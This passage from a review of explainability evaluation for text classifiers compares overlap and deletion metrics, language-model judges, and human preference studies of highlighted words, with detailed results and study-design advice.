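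If the aim is plausibility, the same lesson applies to overlap scores, because they, like BLEU, compare an output with a reference that people produced. Novikova and colleagues blame the poor results of text-generation metrics partly on the assumption that such references are correct and complete, and overlap scores depend on the same assumption about gold spans. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) also makes the comparison with BLEU and warns that similarity to human explanations may not represent human intuition well. The problem is probably milder for highlights, since there are many good ways to say that a hotel has internet access but only a few sensible ways to mark the insult in a short comment. Researchers often use text-generation metrics to score explanations written as sentences, and the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable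 Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that these metrics often correlate poorly with human judgements of explanation quality.

A weak correlation with human judgments doesn't show that a faithfulness metric is wrong. If a classifier relies on "gay" but readers prefer a highlight on "idiot", a deletion test that scores the "gay" highlight higher is a better measure of faithfulness than a metric that matches the readers' preference.

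A study of court cases shows the same kind of disagreement with a real classifier. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a model to predict from a case's text whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. The passages did well on deletion tests, but the model's apparent reasons differed substantially from those of legal experts. These results are compatible because a classifier can rely on passages that no lawyer would cite. The expert evaluation covered only ten cases, and one expert judged all the passages.

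### Guessing the classifier's output

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) compared the two kinds of evaluation directly. The tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative and to tell posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup. The human experiment used a small neural network for each task and four sources of highlights: LIME, deleting one word at a time ("omission"), a gradient-based method ("saliency") and random choice. LIME ran with either 500 or 5,000 altered copies of each text.

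The automatic scores came from two deletion measures. The first, the switching point, is the share of words that must be deleted, most important first, before the classifier changes its label, so a lower score is better. The second is a version of AOPC that deletes only the top ten words, and a higher score is better.

The human test was forward simulation, in which people try to predict a model's output from the input and an explanation. Crowd workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the classifier's label, knowing that the classifier might be wrong. Five workers saw each explanation, which produced 8,100 guesses for the reviews and 7,200 for the newsgroups. Nguyen correlated the share of correct guesses for each explanation with its automatic scores. If the measures agree, the correlation should be negative for the switching point and positive for AOPC.

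| Type of prediction | Reviews, switching point | Reviews, AOPC | Newsgroups, switching point | Newsgroups, AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| True negative | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| False positive | −0.08 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| False negative | −0.28 | 0.37 | −0.18 | 0.34 |

Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, and Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, call them moderate and statistically significant. Both descriptions overstate the results. Novikova and colleagues called a correlation of 0.33 weak, and only two of these sixteen are larger. Ten are significant in the expected direction, four are not significant, and the two for true positives in the newsgroups are significant in the opposite direction.

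The correlations with AOPC are not higher partly because workers could read the text as well as the highlights. For true positives in the newsgroups, workers guessed correctly 66.4% of the time with ten random words highlighted and 65.2% with ten words chosen by omission, so the better highlights did not help. The highlights mattered more when the classifier was wrong. For false negatives among the reviews, accuracy was 35.5% with ten random words and 78.1% with ten words chosen by omission. The correlations with AOPC are highest for false negatives on both tasks. Chance must also have lowered the correlations, since only five workers judged each explanation.

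In other cases, the highlights scored well on deletion but people misunderstood them. The classifier confidently assigned one email from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary". All the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and deleting a few was enough to change the label. But workers could tell from the text that the email came from the atheism newsgroup, so they guessed that label. Both scores are worth keeping, because the highlighted words mattered to the classifier but didn't show people what it had decided.

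Average scores again agreed with human judges much better than individual scores did. The table shows each method's average scores on the neural network, and the "Guesses" columns show the share of correct guesses.

| Method | Reviews, AOPC | Reviews, guesses | Newsgroups, AOPC | Newsgroups, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.008 | 52.2% | 0.011 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 0.213 | 79.8% | 0.128 | 74.0% |
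| LIME, 5,000 copies | 0.243 | 85.1% | 0.139 | 76.1% |
| Saliency | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.142 | 79.0% |
| Omission | 0.244 | 86.8% | 0.142 | 74.4% |

AOPC and the human test both clearly separate random words from real explanations and rank LIME with 500 copies below LIME with 5,000. They agree less well on the three best methods, whose scores are close together. For the newsgroups, omission had the highest AOPC by a small margin but came third in the human test.

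Nguyen's study is closer to ToxCCIn than the text-generation papers are, since it concerns highlighted words and text classifiers. But Nguyen did not measure overlap with annotated spans or ask workers which explanation they preferred, so the study can't show whether people would prefer the explanations of a classifier with higher overlap. The workers guessed the classifier's output, which has a right answer regardless of their preferences, so this task measures something different from plausibility.

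### Language models as judges

To avoid the cost of human studies, researchers have begun to ask language models to judge explanations. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on explanations of image classifiers called concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on concepts with names people understand and then use those scores to choose a label. Each explanation lists up to five concepts that contributed most to the label.

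People compared explanations from two classifiers for the same image and chose the more useful one, or called them equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, counting both kinds of tie as one answer, and 12.1% had no majority.

Five small open-weight models then scored each explanation separately from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the scores. Where people had a clear favourite, the total matched their choice 70.7% of the time, against 50% for random rankings. This rose to 83.3% where people were unanimous. With ties included, agreement was 56.9%, against 34.9% by chance. The researchers chose this scale and way of combining scores because it best matched these same human choices, so agreement might be somewhat lower on new data.

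They scored explanations separately because direct comparison proved unstable. When they showed a model two explanations and then swapped their order, its answer changed in 17.2% to 33.2% of cases, depending on the model. This problem may also affect language models used to compare highlights in toxic comments, so it is worth checking for. The agreement figures are harder to apply to toxic comments, because judging whether a concept fits a picture of a bird differs from judging which words justify calling a comment toxic.

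In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had judges compare rewrites of toxic sentences rather than explanations. A language model rewrote 60 sentences, half of them from HateXplain, once changing only the marked harmful spans and once free to change anything. All 31 annotators compared every pair. More of them chose the free rewrite for 39 sentences and the span-guided one for 15, and the other six had no clear winner.

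GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also preferred free rewriting overall, and agreed with the human choice on 67.4% and 68.9% of the sentences where both the model and the human judges had a clear preference. A judge that always chose the free rewrite would have matched people on 39 of the 54 sentences with a human winner, or 72%. Cohen's kappa was close to zero, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

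The models also missed the main pattern in the human choices. Span-guided rewriting won 14 times and free rewriting 13 among sentences that Park classed as strongly toxic, but free rewriting won 26 to 1 among the mild ones. Neither model's choices showed a comparable difference between the two groups. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better, but the result shows that a judge can pick the overall winner without tracking people's reasons for choosing.

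Park also tried a simpler automatic score, which combined the drop in toxicity according to Perspective API with similarity to the original sentence. On the 30 HateXplain pairs, span-guided rewriting won 86.7% of the time when only similarity counted and 23.3% when only toxicity counted. Similarity can also be misleading, because a rewrite can keep nearly all the words and still reverse the meaning, as when one span-guided rewrite changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment".

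Other studies report higher agreement. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.89 between ChatGPT's ratings of written explanations and human ratings, with weaker agreement for explanations of implicit hate speech than for logical reasoning or misinformation. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues had a language model rate LIME, SHAP and other explanations of predictions from tabular data. They found a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, but don't treat the model's ratings as a direct substitute for them.

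A language model that agreed perfectly with people would still judge only plausibility, though at lower cost. *XAI-Arena* includes faithfulness among the eight qualities to rate, but its judge receives a description of the model, the prediction and the explanation, and does not run the classifier to see what changes the output. *CBX-Bench* defines faithfulness in its instructions as whether the weights "reflect plausible discriminative importance", which a judge can answer without knowing how the classifier works. Karadag and colleagues accordingly warn that a top ranking does not prove an explanation fully faithful.

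## Studies in which people choose between two classifiers' explanations

Language models are used in place of people to judge explanations, so their agreement with people matters only if human choices are useful. In the usual experiment, people see the same text with two explanations, each from a different classifier, and choose the better one. Xiang and colleagues compared BERT-MT with logistic regression in this way, and a few studies of other classifiers help interpret their results.

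### Why ask people

Strout and colleagues argue that people should evaluate machine explanations directly, because the explanations are meant to help users and because one that differs from a human's can still justify the decision well. They add that researchers often avoid human evaluation because it is slow and difficult.

The second reason is that overlap scores can penalize reasonable explanations. If annotators marked only "coward" in a post, an explanation that highlights "clown" scores 0, even if readers would consider "clown" a good reason to call the post toxic.

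Xiang and colleagues describe explanations as being "for human consumption", so they define an interpretable model by what people would accept as a justification. A user study tests that definition more directly than comparing explanations with annotated spans, because the people who marked the spans never saw the explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish experiments with real users doing their real task, experiments with lay people doing a simplified task, and automatic scores that need no people. They consider automatic scores most appropriate after earlier work, for example with human subjects, has validated what the scores measure. By that standard, researchers should find out whether people like high-overlap explanations before relying on overlap. One of their simplified tasks is choosing between two explanations,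 which they call a basic test of "face-validity", meaning whether an explanation looks right to the reader.

In some studies, one of the two classifiers is known to be better. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and another on a copy of the posts from which they had removed many words that would not be useful clues elsewhere. On web pages about the two subjects, the first classifier was right 57.3% of the time and the second 69.0%. The first did better on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%), so anyone relying on that accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. Crowd workers saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, with six words for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They usually chose correctly with every explanation method in the study.

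In the next three studies, participants judged which explanation was better. There is no comparable way to check their answers, so the results record what they preferred.

### Three words from each toxicity classifier

For their user study, Xiang and colleagues selected 400 toxic posts from their Civil Comments test data and 237 offensive posts from the test set of OLID, a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets. They had not trained BERT-MT on any OLID data. Each classifier's explanation was the three words it scored highest.

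Annotators judged whether each post was toxic and picked the classifier with the better explanation, or neither. They did not know the classifiers' names or the order in which the explanations appeared. BERT-MT splits text into word pieces and logistic regression reduces words to their dictionary forms, so annotators could have learned to recognise each classifier by its output. To prevent this, the researchers converted both explanations to the same format.

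The annotators agreed in 78% of cases, and the results include only those cases. Xiang and colleagues also left out 22 posts that both annotators considered non-toxic.

| Preferred explanation | Civil Comments | OLID | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-MT | 59.4% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| No preference | 14.2% | 39.6% | 22.3% |

Annotators preferred BERT-MT's explanations on 53.7% of posts and logistic regression's on 24.0%, and had no preference on the remaining 22.3%. Excluding ties, they preferred BERT-MT's on 69% of posts.

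That share is also 69% on each dataset separately, so when annotators had a preference, they favoured BERT-MT as strongly on OLID's tweets as on the comments it had been trained to classify. BERT-MT's lead looks smaller on OLID only because ties were almost three times as common there.

In the examples Xiang and colleagues examined, people tended to prefer BERT-MT's explanations when context mattered. Logistic regression picked words that are frequent in toxic posts, including the names of certain groups of people, even when their use in the post was harmless. BERT-MT also had an advantage when users had altered a toxic word to avoid censorship, because it could still recognise a piece of the word.

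Annotators preferred logistic regression's explanation when it was more complete. In one post it picked out "coward" and "clown", both of which BERT-MT scored as non-toxic. The researchers say that logistic regression tends to mark more words, but that can't have been the advantage, because annotators saw three words from each classifier. A more likely reason is that its second and third words were better. BERT-MT's training pushes every score towards 0 or 1. If it scores only one word in a post as toxic, the other two places go to words it scored as harmless, whereas logistic regression may still pick out moderately rude words.

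Some ties occurred on posts with an obvious insult that both classifiers found. Others occurred when the toxicity was indirect, for instance because it depended on a negation, and both explanations were poor. Xiang and colleagues also list altered words among the cases where both classifiers failed, so BERT-MT's advantage with such words must be limited. They do not say how many ties were of each kind, so the 39.6% tie rate on OLID could reflect many good explanations or many poor ones.

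Explanations are hard to judge even one at a time when the toxicity is indirect. Muscato and colleagues asked five people of varied backgrounds to rate, from 1 to 5, a classifier's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts, and found low agreement. In one example, a post called some Muslims worthless dogs and terrorists, and four people rated the plausibility of the highlights 4 and one rated it 3. In another, a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers attributed this disagreement to the joke's implicit meaning, which depends on context.

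### Two networks that differ in one respect

BERT-MT and logistic regression differ in so many ways that the ToxCCIn result can't show which difference people responded to. Strout and colleagues designed a more controlled comparison to test whether training a classifier on people's explanations for their labels improves the classifier's own explanations.

They took two networks from *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016). Both are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, which here turn each sentence of a film review into a list of numbers **v**ᵢ. The review as a whole is a weighted sum of its sentences:

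**d** = *w*₁**v**₁ + *w*₂**v**₂ + … + *w*ₙ**v**ₙ

The network then predicts from **d** whether the review is positive or negative. In the first network, RA-CNN, the weight *w*ᵢ is the estimated probability that a person would mark the sentence as a reason for the label. RA-CNN learns to estimate this from human rationales. In the second, AT-CNN, the weights are attention weights learned from the labels of whole reviews. Each network's explanation of a prediction is the three sentences with the largest weights.

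Strout and colleagues trained both networks on 1,800 film reviews, evenly divided between positive and negative. The reviews averaged 32 sentences, of which people had marked about eight as reasons. Only RA-CNN used these marks. On 200 other reviews, RA-CNN classified 90.0% correctly and AT-CNN 88.5%. The user study used the 166 reviews that both networks classified correctly.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, saw a review's classification and two copies of the review in random order, each with three sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification, or called the two equal. The researchers accepted only workers with the platform's "Master" qualification and discarded the answers of anyone who failed a test question. At least two of the remaining workers had to agree on each review. Three workers were enough for over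 90% of reviews, and a fourth broke the tie on the others.

The workers chose RA-CNN's explanation for 72 reviews (43%) and AT-CNN's for 34 (20%), and called the two equal for 60 (36%). Excluding ties, they chose RA-CNN's for 68% of reviews. This is close to BERT-MT's 69%, but the texts, judges and highlights were so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

Sample explanations suggest why workers preferred RA-CNN's choices. For one positive review, RA-CNN's top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while AT-CNN's top two described the plot, a marriage between prestigious New York families. Both networks also chose a sentence praising the supporting cast. For a negative review, both chose a sentence about "how truly awful" the film was. RA-CNN ranked it second, after a sentence about jokes that fall flat, and AT-CNN ranked it third, after two sentences mainly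 about the plot.

AT-CNN's loss raised doubts about whether its explanations were any good, so Strout and colleagues also compared them with three sentences chosen at random. AT-CNN won on 57% of the reviews and the random sentences on 16%, with 27% ties, so AT-CNN won 79% of the decided cases. Random selection is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because in a review with eight marked sentences out of 32, three random sentences include at least one marked sentence 59% of the time. Attention therefore found useful sentences without human help, and learning from human rationales improved the explanations further.

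The ties in the main comparison also bear on the claim that different explanations can be equally good. The two networks chose the same three sentences in 1.2% of the reviews, shared two in 22.2%, and shared one or none in the remaining 76.6%. Workers called the explanations equal in 36% of the reviews. Even if that included every review with two or three shared sentences, at least one review in eight was a tie between explanations with at most one sentence in common. Some of these pairs may have been equally bad, since workers could also choose "equal" when neither explanation supported the label. But if any were equally good, an overlap score based on a single set of marked sentences could easily have rated one well below the other.

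The researchers also read the explanations for reviews that both networks misclassified. RA-CNN tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while AT-CNN highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. The researchers consider the sample too small for a conclusion. It had only about nine reviews, judging by the two accuracy figures.

### A winner that never saw human marks

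People can also prefer the explanations of a classifier that was not trained on human marks. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, compared the attention weights of an ordinary LSTM with those of a version they had modified to make its attention more meaningful.

An LSTM produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. Attention then combines the hidden states **h**ₜ into one summary, using weights αₜ that add up to 1:

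**c** = α₁**h**₁ + α₂**h**₂ + … + αₙ**h**ₙ

If the hidden states are nearly the same, the summary is nearly the same whatever the weights are, so a heat map of the weights could highlight any word while the prediction stayed the same. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs are very similar. They measured the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all of them, which is 1 when the states all point in the same direction. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the average was 0.53.

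Their modified version, the Diversity LSTM, is trained with a penalty for similar hidden states. This lowered the figure on Yelp to 0.06 and reduced accuracy only slightly, from 95.6% to 95.4%. It also changed the explanations considerably. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the text, while the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1%. Across four sets of reviews, the Diversity LSTM also gave adjectives about 49% more attention than the ordinary version did.

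The user study covered 200 texts from each of four datasets: Yelp, SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), Quora question pairs (do two questions mean the same?) and bAbI (simple questions about very short stories). Fifteen computer science graduates saw the text, both heat maps and both predictions. They chose which heat map explained the prediction better overall, which better covered all the necessary words (completeness) and which better avoided unnecessary words (correctness). Three people judged each text, and the majority decided. They could not declare a tie, but they could skip a text if they couldn't make a clear decision.

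| Dataset | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Quora question pairs | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

The table shows how often people chose the Diversity LSTM's explanations. Yelp is the closest match to the other two studies because the task is to classify a single text. The 72.3% on Yelp is comparable with the 69% and 68% of decided cases in which people chose the explanations from BERT-MT and RA-CNN.

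On Yelp, the Diversity LSTM did much better on correctness than on completeness, as one would expect if its main improvement was to stop highlighting punctuation. The overall preference was closer to the completeness figure, which suggests that people comparing heat maps of reviews care a good deal about whether the important words are highlighted, and not only about unnecessary highlighting. Completeness also helped logistic regression against BERT-MT.

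### Do people reward imitation of annotators?

BERT-MT and RA-CNN, the winners of the first two studies, had both learned from human marks. People choosing between two highlights may well pick the one closer to what they would have highlighted themselves. If so, a classifier that has learned to copy annotators has an advantage in a preference study, much as it does when explanations are scored by overlap. In a preference study, though, the judges compare explanations with marks they imagine instead of marks the researchers collected in advance.

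Strout and colleagues tested whether training on human rationales leads to explanations that people prefer, and their two networks differed only in that training. This design suits that question, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat a preference study as independent confirmation of an overlap score, because the same training may have raised both.

How much this training helped BERT-MT is unknown because, unlike logistic regression, BERT-MT was also pre-trained on large amounts of text and used context. Xiang and colleagues could have tested the effect by asking annotators to compare BERT-MT with a version that had the same architecture and learned only from post labels, but their user study included only BERT-MT and logistic regression.

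*UNIREX* (2021) offers more direct evidence that people like what annotators mark. Five annotators rated how well highlighted words in 50 sentences from film reviews fitted the predicted label. The words that earlier annotators had marked received the highest average rating, 4.00 out of 5. A model that had learned to imitate such marks came second, at 3.96, and it matched them more closely than any other model in the study. The human marks had an advantage because they always appeared with the correct label.

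People also preferred explanations from models trained on explanations in a study where the explanations were written sentences. *HateCOT* (2024) describes a dataset that adds explanations to examples of offensive speech, and compares three language models with versions first trained on this dataset. For 150 posts that both versions labeled the same way, annotators chose the explanation better suited to content moderation. They preferred the versions with the extra training, both by total votes and by majority.

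People preferred the Diversity LSTM's explanations even though the model was not trained on human marks. They may still have preferred them because they resembled such marks. The model's attention moved from punctuation to adjectives, and people who explain why a review is positive or negative also mark words like "terrible" rather than commas. Mohankumar and colleagues did not compare their heat maps with human marks, so nobody knows how much closer the Diversity LSTM came to them.

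### When overlap and preference rank classifiers differently

In the user study by Xiang and colleagues, people chose BERT-MT's explanations more often than logistic regression's. BERT-MT also had the higher overlap score, 0.784 to 0.120. This agreement is weak evidence that overlap predicts preference, because with only two classifiers, two unrelated measures would agree on the winner half the time.

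BERT-MT's overlap score was more than six times that of logistic regression, but annotators chose its explanations only a little more than twice as often. The lead was smaller in the user study partly because the overlap test penalised logistic regression for every harmless word with a positive weight, while the user study showed only its top three words. The user study therefore better indicates the size of BERT-MT's advantage with readers, though it ranked the classifiers in the same order.

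Xiang and colleagues chose BERT-MT as the neural model for the user study because its explanations looked better to them, although the version built on ELECTRA had a marginally higher overlap score.

A stronger test would compare the two measures post by post, to see how often people prefer the explanation with the higher overlap. Xiang and colleagues report only averages. Strout and colleagues would have needed to collect human annotations for this comparison, because their test reviews had none.

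*UNIREX* reports ratings for four models, which rank differently depending on the measure. All four were trained using human marks, with varying success. The table shows how closely their highlights matched the marks, how people rated the highlights, and how often people could guess the model's label from the text and highlights.

| Source of the highlights | Token F1 | Rating (1 to 5) | Correct guesses |
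|---|---|---|---|
| DLM-FP | 72.8 | 3.96 | 83.6% |
| A2R+P | 71.0 | 2.97 | 41.2% |
| SGT+P | 51.0 | 3.64 | 80.8% |
| AA-FP | 50.2 | 3.26 | 72.0% |

DLM-FP, which uses a separate language model to pick the words, ranked first on every measure. A2R+P, which selects words and predicts the label from those words alone, was a close second on overlap but last in people's ratings. The other two models kept the same relative order on every measure. Annotators agreed only slightly on the ratings (a kappa of 0.16), so small differences mean little, but A2R+P's drop from second to last is large enough to take seriously.

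People judged A2R+P unfavorably because it often predicted the wrong label. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", it highlighted mostly the same words as DLM-FP and the human annotators, but it classified the sentence as positive. All five annotators gave its explanation the lowest possible rating. DLM-FP classified the sentence as negative, and its explanation received an average rating of 4.8.

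An overlap score does not depend on the predicted label, so it could not show that A2R+P's highlights contradicted its prediction. People who saw the label noticed the contradiction at once. The film-review comparison between RA-CNN and AT-CNN could not have revealed such a contradiction, because it included only reviews that both networks had classified correctly.

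## Design choices in a preference study

The choice of texts, classifiers and judges can change which explanation wins or what the win means. So can the number of highlighted words and the wording of the question.

### Separating the classifier from the explanation method

BERT-MT and logistic regression differ in architecture and training, and BERT-MT also classified better in ToxCCIn, with a macro-F1 of 0.891 against 0.826 for logistic regression. Any of these differences could have led annotators to prefer BERT-MT's explanations.

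The source of the highlights differed as well, because each classifier supplied its own word scores. A crossed design separates the two by applying both explanation methods to both classifiers, for example:

| | Own word scores | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-MT | A | B |
| Logistic regression | C | D |

Xiang and colleagues compared A with C. Comparing B with D would change only the classifier, and comparing A with B would change only the method. If judges preferred A to C but had no preference between B and D, BERT-MT's advantage would come from how it scores words, and LIME would not reproduce that advantage. If they preferred A to C and B to D, the classifier itself would be the more likely cause.

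In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested nine ways of choosing highlights, including at random, on each of two convolutional networks, one of which they deliberately trained badly. Judges saw both networks' highlights on the same text and chose the more reasonable network. Each choice was scored from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). On Amazon product reviews, no method scored significantly better than random highlights. On scientific abstracts that both networks had classified correctly, a method that traces the output back to short phrases scored 0.24, while random words scored −0.05. If the researchers had used only random-looking or weak highlights, they might have concluded that nobody could tell the networks apart.

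Crossing doesn't show whether training or architecture made a classifier's explanations better. To find out, researchers need two versions of one network that differ in a single respect, as RA-CNN and AT-CNN nearly do. Even then, the result may depend on the training run. Strout and colleagues trained each network several times and used the most accurate run, so they compared two trained networks rather than two ways of training. ToxCCIn used BERT-MT instead of the ELECTRA version because its explanations looked better, which gave the neural side an advantage. It would be safer to use several runs of each classifier and to choose them before looking at any explanations.

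### Toxic posts, correct predictions and errors

The ToxCCIn user study used only comments labelled toxic, but the classifiers would not have flagged all of them. On the full test data, BERT-MT caught 90.3% of toxic comments and logistic regression caught 82.3%. If the 400 comments in the user study were typical, BERT-MT missed about 39 and logistic regression about 71. Xiang and colleagues don't mention removing the missed comments. For those comments, the three "most toxic" words explain a label that the classifier did not give.

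Using only toxic posts also leaves out harmless posts that a classifier wrongly flags. The people who wrote those posts have the best grounds for appeal, so a study meant to inform appeals should include wrongly flagged posts.

Strout and colleagues kept only texts that both classifiers get right, so judges couldn't reward a classifier merely for its correct label. But this also removed the cases that might reveal which classifier is worse. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead chose texts to which both networks gave the same label, half of them correctly and half incorrectly. The method that scored 0.24 on correctly classified abstracts scored −0.01 on misclassified ones, so its overall score of 0.12 describes neither group. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the evidence for a wrong prediction is usually unconvincing even when it comes from a good classifier. Studies should therefore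 report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

### How many words to show

Showing three words from each classifier misrepresents both, even though it looks fair. Suppose six words push logistic regression towards "toxic", with contributions of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The top three make up 2.9 of the total of 4.7, or 62%, so judges miss more than a third of the evidence. In BERT-MT, only the top word counts towards the post's score, so the other two words shown don't affect it. Showing one word would represent BERT-MT exactly but would cover only 26% of the evidence from logistic regression.

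Letting each classifier show as many words as it used could bias the comparison toward longer explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that when two explanations were about equally good, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. This probably hurt one of their own methods, which highlighted fewer phrases for the better network because that network concentrated on a few relevant ones. If logistic regression showed six words and BERT-MT one, people might prefer logistic regression only because its explanation was longer.

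Very short explanations can also fail to inform people. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that can highlight any chosen share of a text. Crowd workers saw only the highlighted parts of film reviews and guessed the classifier's label. With 10% of the text, they guessed correctly 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random words. The benefit of seeing more text began to level off at around 40%. Three words make up only 6% to 8% of a comment of 40 to 50 words. The comparison with film reviews is loose, because a single insult can settle whether a comment is toxic, whereas a review often mixes praise and criticism.

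No explanation length is neutral, so it makes sense to test several. If BERT-MT wins with both one word and three, the number of words is unlikely to explain its lead. Showing more than one item also avoids wasting comparisons on identical explanations. RA-CNN and AT-CNN had the same top sentence in 18.6% of reviews, so showing only that sentence would have made those pairs identical.

### How readers see highlighted words

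Judges may also respond to the appearance of the words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the strength of each word's colour indicating its importance to a model. For one word in each sentence, workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. The colours were random, so longer words had no stronger colours on average. Workers still rated longer words as more important, up to about eight characters, after which the ratings fell.

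The researchers repeated the study with German sentences and then with scores from a real classifier. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but the word's position in the sentence affected them only in German. In the first two studies, ratings also rose during the session.

People's own opinions also affected the ratings. In the first study, workers gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, even after accounting for colour. One worker gave a full stop coloured red only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why it would be important. If a classifier really did rely on punctuation, that would be hard to convey to this worker.

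Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) report in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the colouring of neighbouring words can also affect how important a word seems. For example, the rating of "York" may depend on how strongly "New" is coloured. With random colours, a strongly coloured word raised the rating of the word to its right if the two formed a phrase, and tended to lower it if they did not. The pattern differed somewhat with SHAP scores. A classifier that highlights whole phrases may therefore impress readers differently from one that highlights scattered words, even if the word scores are the same.

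These experiments measured perceived importance, not preference, so they don't show that people prefer explanations that highlight longer words. But researchers can easily check whether one classifier's highlighted words are longer than another's, and include word length in the analysis if they are. Changing the display can also help, since the effect of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars of equal width, although most of the other effects remained.

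Xiang and colleagues converted both explanations to the same format so that word pieces wouldn't reveal the model. If such a conversion turns pieces into whole words, it can hide the cause of an error. In the comment about Doug Ford, judges would see "magnificient" and might wonder why anyone would consider it toxic, but they wouldn't see which piece caused the error. Phrases that break off in odd places also put people off. Some of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants marked down a highlight that started at the end of one sentence and ran into the next.

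### What to ask, and whether to show the prediction

Xiang and colleagues asked which explanation was better, Strout and colleagues asked which sentences best supported the classification, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked which model was more reasonable. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a post reads "Typical Trump voter, what an idiot", and one classifier highlights "idiot" while another highlights "idiot" and "Trump". A participant who is asked which highlight better supports the label "toxic" might call them equal or choose the longer one, but a participant who is asked which classifier to trust would have reason to avoid the one that reacts to a politician's name.

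Asking judges which explanation is "better" leaves them to decide what counts as better. *Findings of MEGA* (2025), which compares two ways of explaining maths problems, treats "better" as potentially ambiguous even in the question "Which explanation was better to understand?" Students in the study had space to write down their reasons.

Which explanation people prefer can depend on the criterion they are asked to judge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people to rank written explanations of fact-checking decisions on five criteria. One version ranked first for helpfulness, coverage and lack of redundancy, and another for consistency and overall quality. The judges barely agreed on helpfulness (0.003 to 0.079 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings), so the order of the two versions is uncertain.

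The question participants are asked should depend on how the explanations will be used. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* points out that a reader may find an explanation of why a claim is misleading both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim. If the highlights are for moderators, it would be more informative to ask which highlights would help them decide an appeal.

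Judges who are asked whether the highlighted words support a label need to see that label. Without it, they can't notice when the highlighted words contradict the prediction, as they did with A2R+P. Showing the label creates a problem only when the two classifiers disagree, because people may then choose the explanation with the correct label. Posts on which the classifiers disagree are worth including, but they need a separate analysis.

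### Ties, choices and ratings

Without a tie option, judges who see no difference have to pick at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. If the 60 ties in the comparison of RA-CNN and AT-CNN had split evenly, RA-CNN would have won 102 of 166 reviews, or 61% instead of 68%. In ToxCCIn, splitting the ties evenly would lower BERT-MT's share from 69% to 66% on Civil Comments but to 61% on OLID, which would suggest a difference between the datasets that doesn't appear in the decided cases.

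A single "no preference" option doesn't show whether participants found both explanations good or both bad. *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of two ways of explaining a robot's behaviour in a group, had a separate answer for each case. In 80 comparisons, participants chose one kind of explanation 45 times and the other 23 times, called both acceptable 7 times and rejected both 5 times.

Participants in *HiBRIDGE* also rated the explanations separately, and the average ratings did not differ significantly (3.59 against 3.34). Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They compared two kinds of written explanation for predictions about telephone customers and smokers. One kind used features chosen partly because people found them easy to understand, and the other used the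 most informative features. In one group, 59 people rated each explanation on a scale from 10 to 50, and in another, 60 people chose the one they understood better.

| | Average rating advantage | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | 1.03 points (not significant) | 64.5% |
| Smokers | 0.08 points (not significant) | 71.6% |

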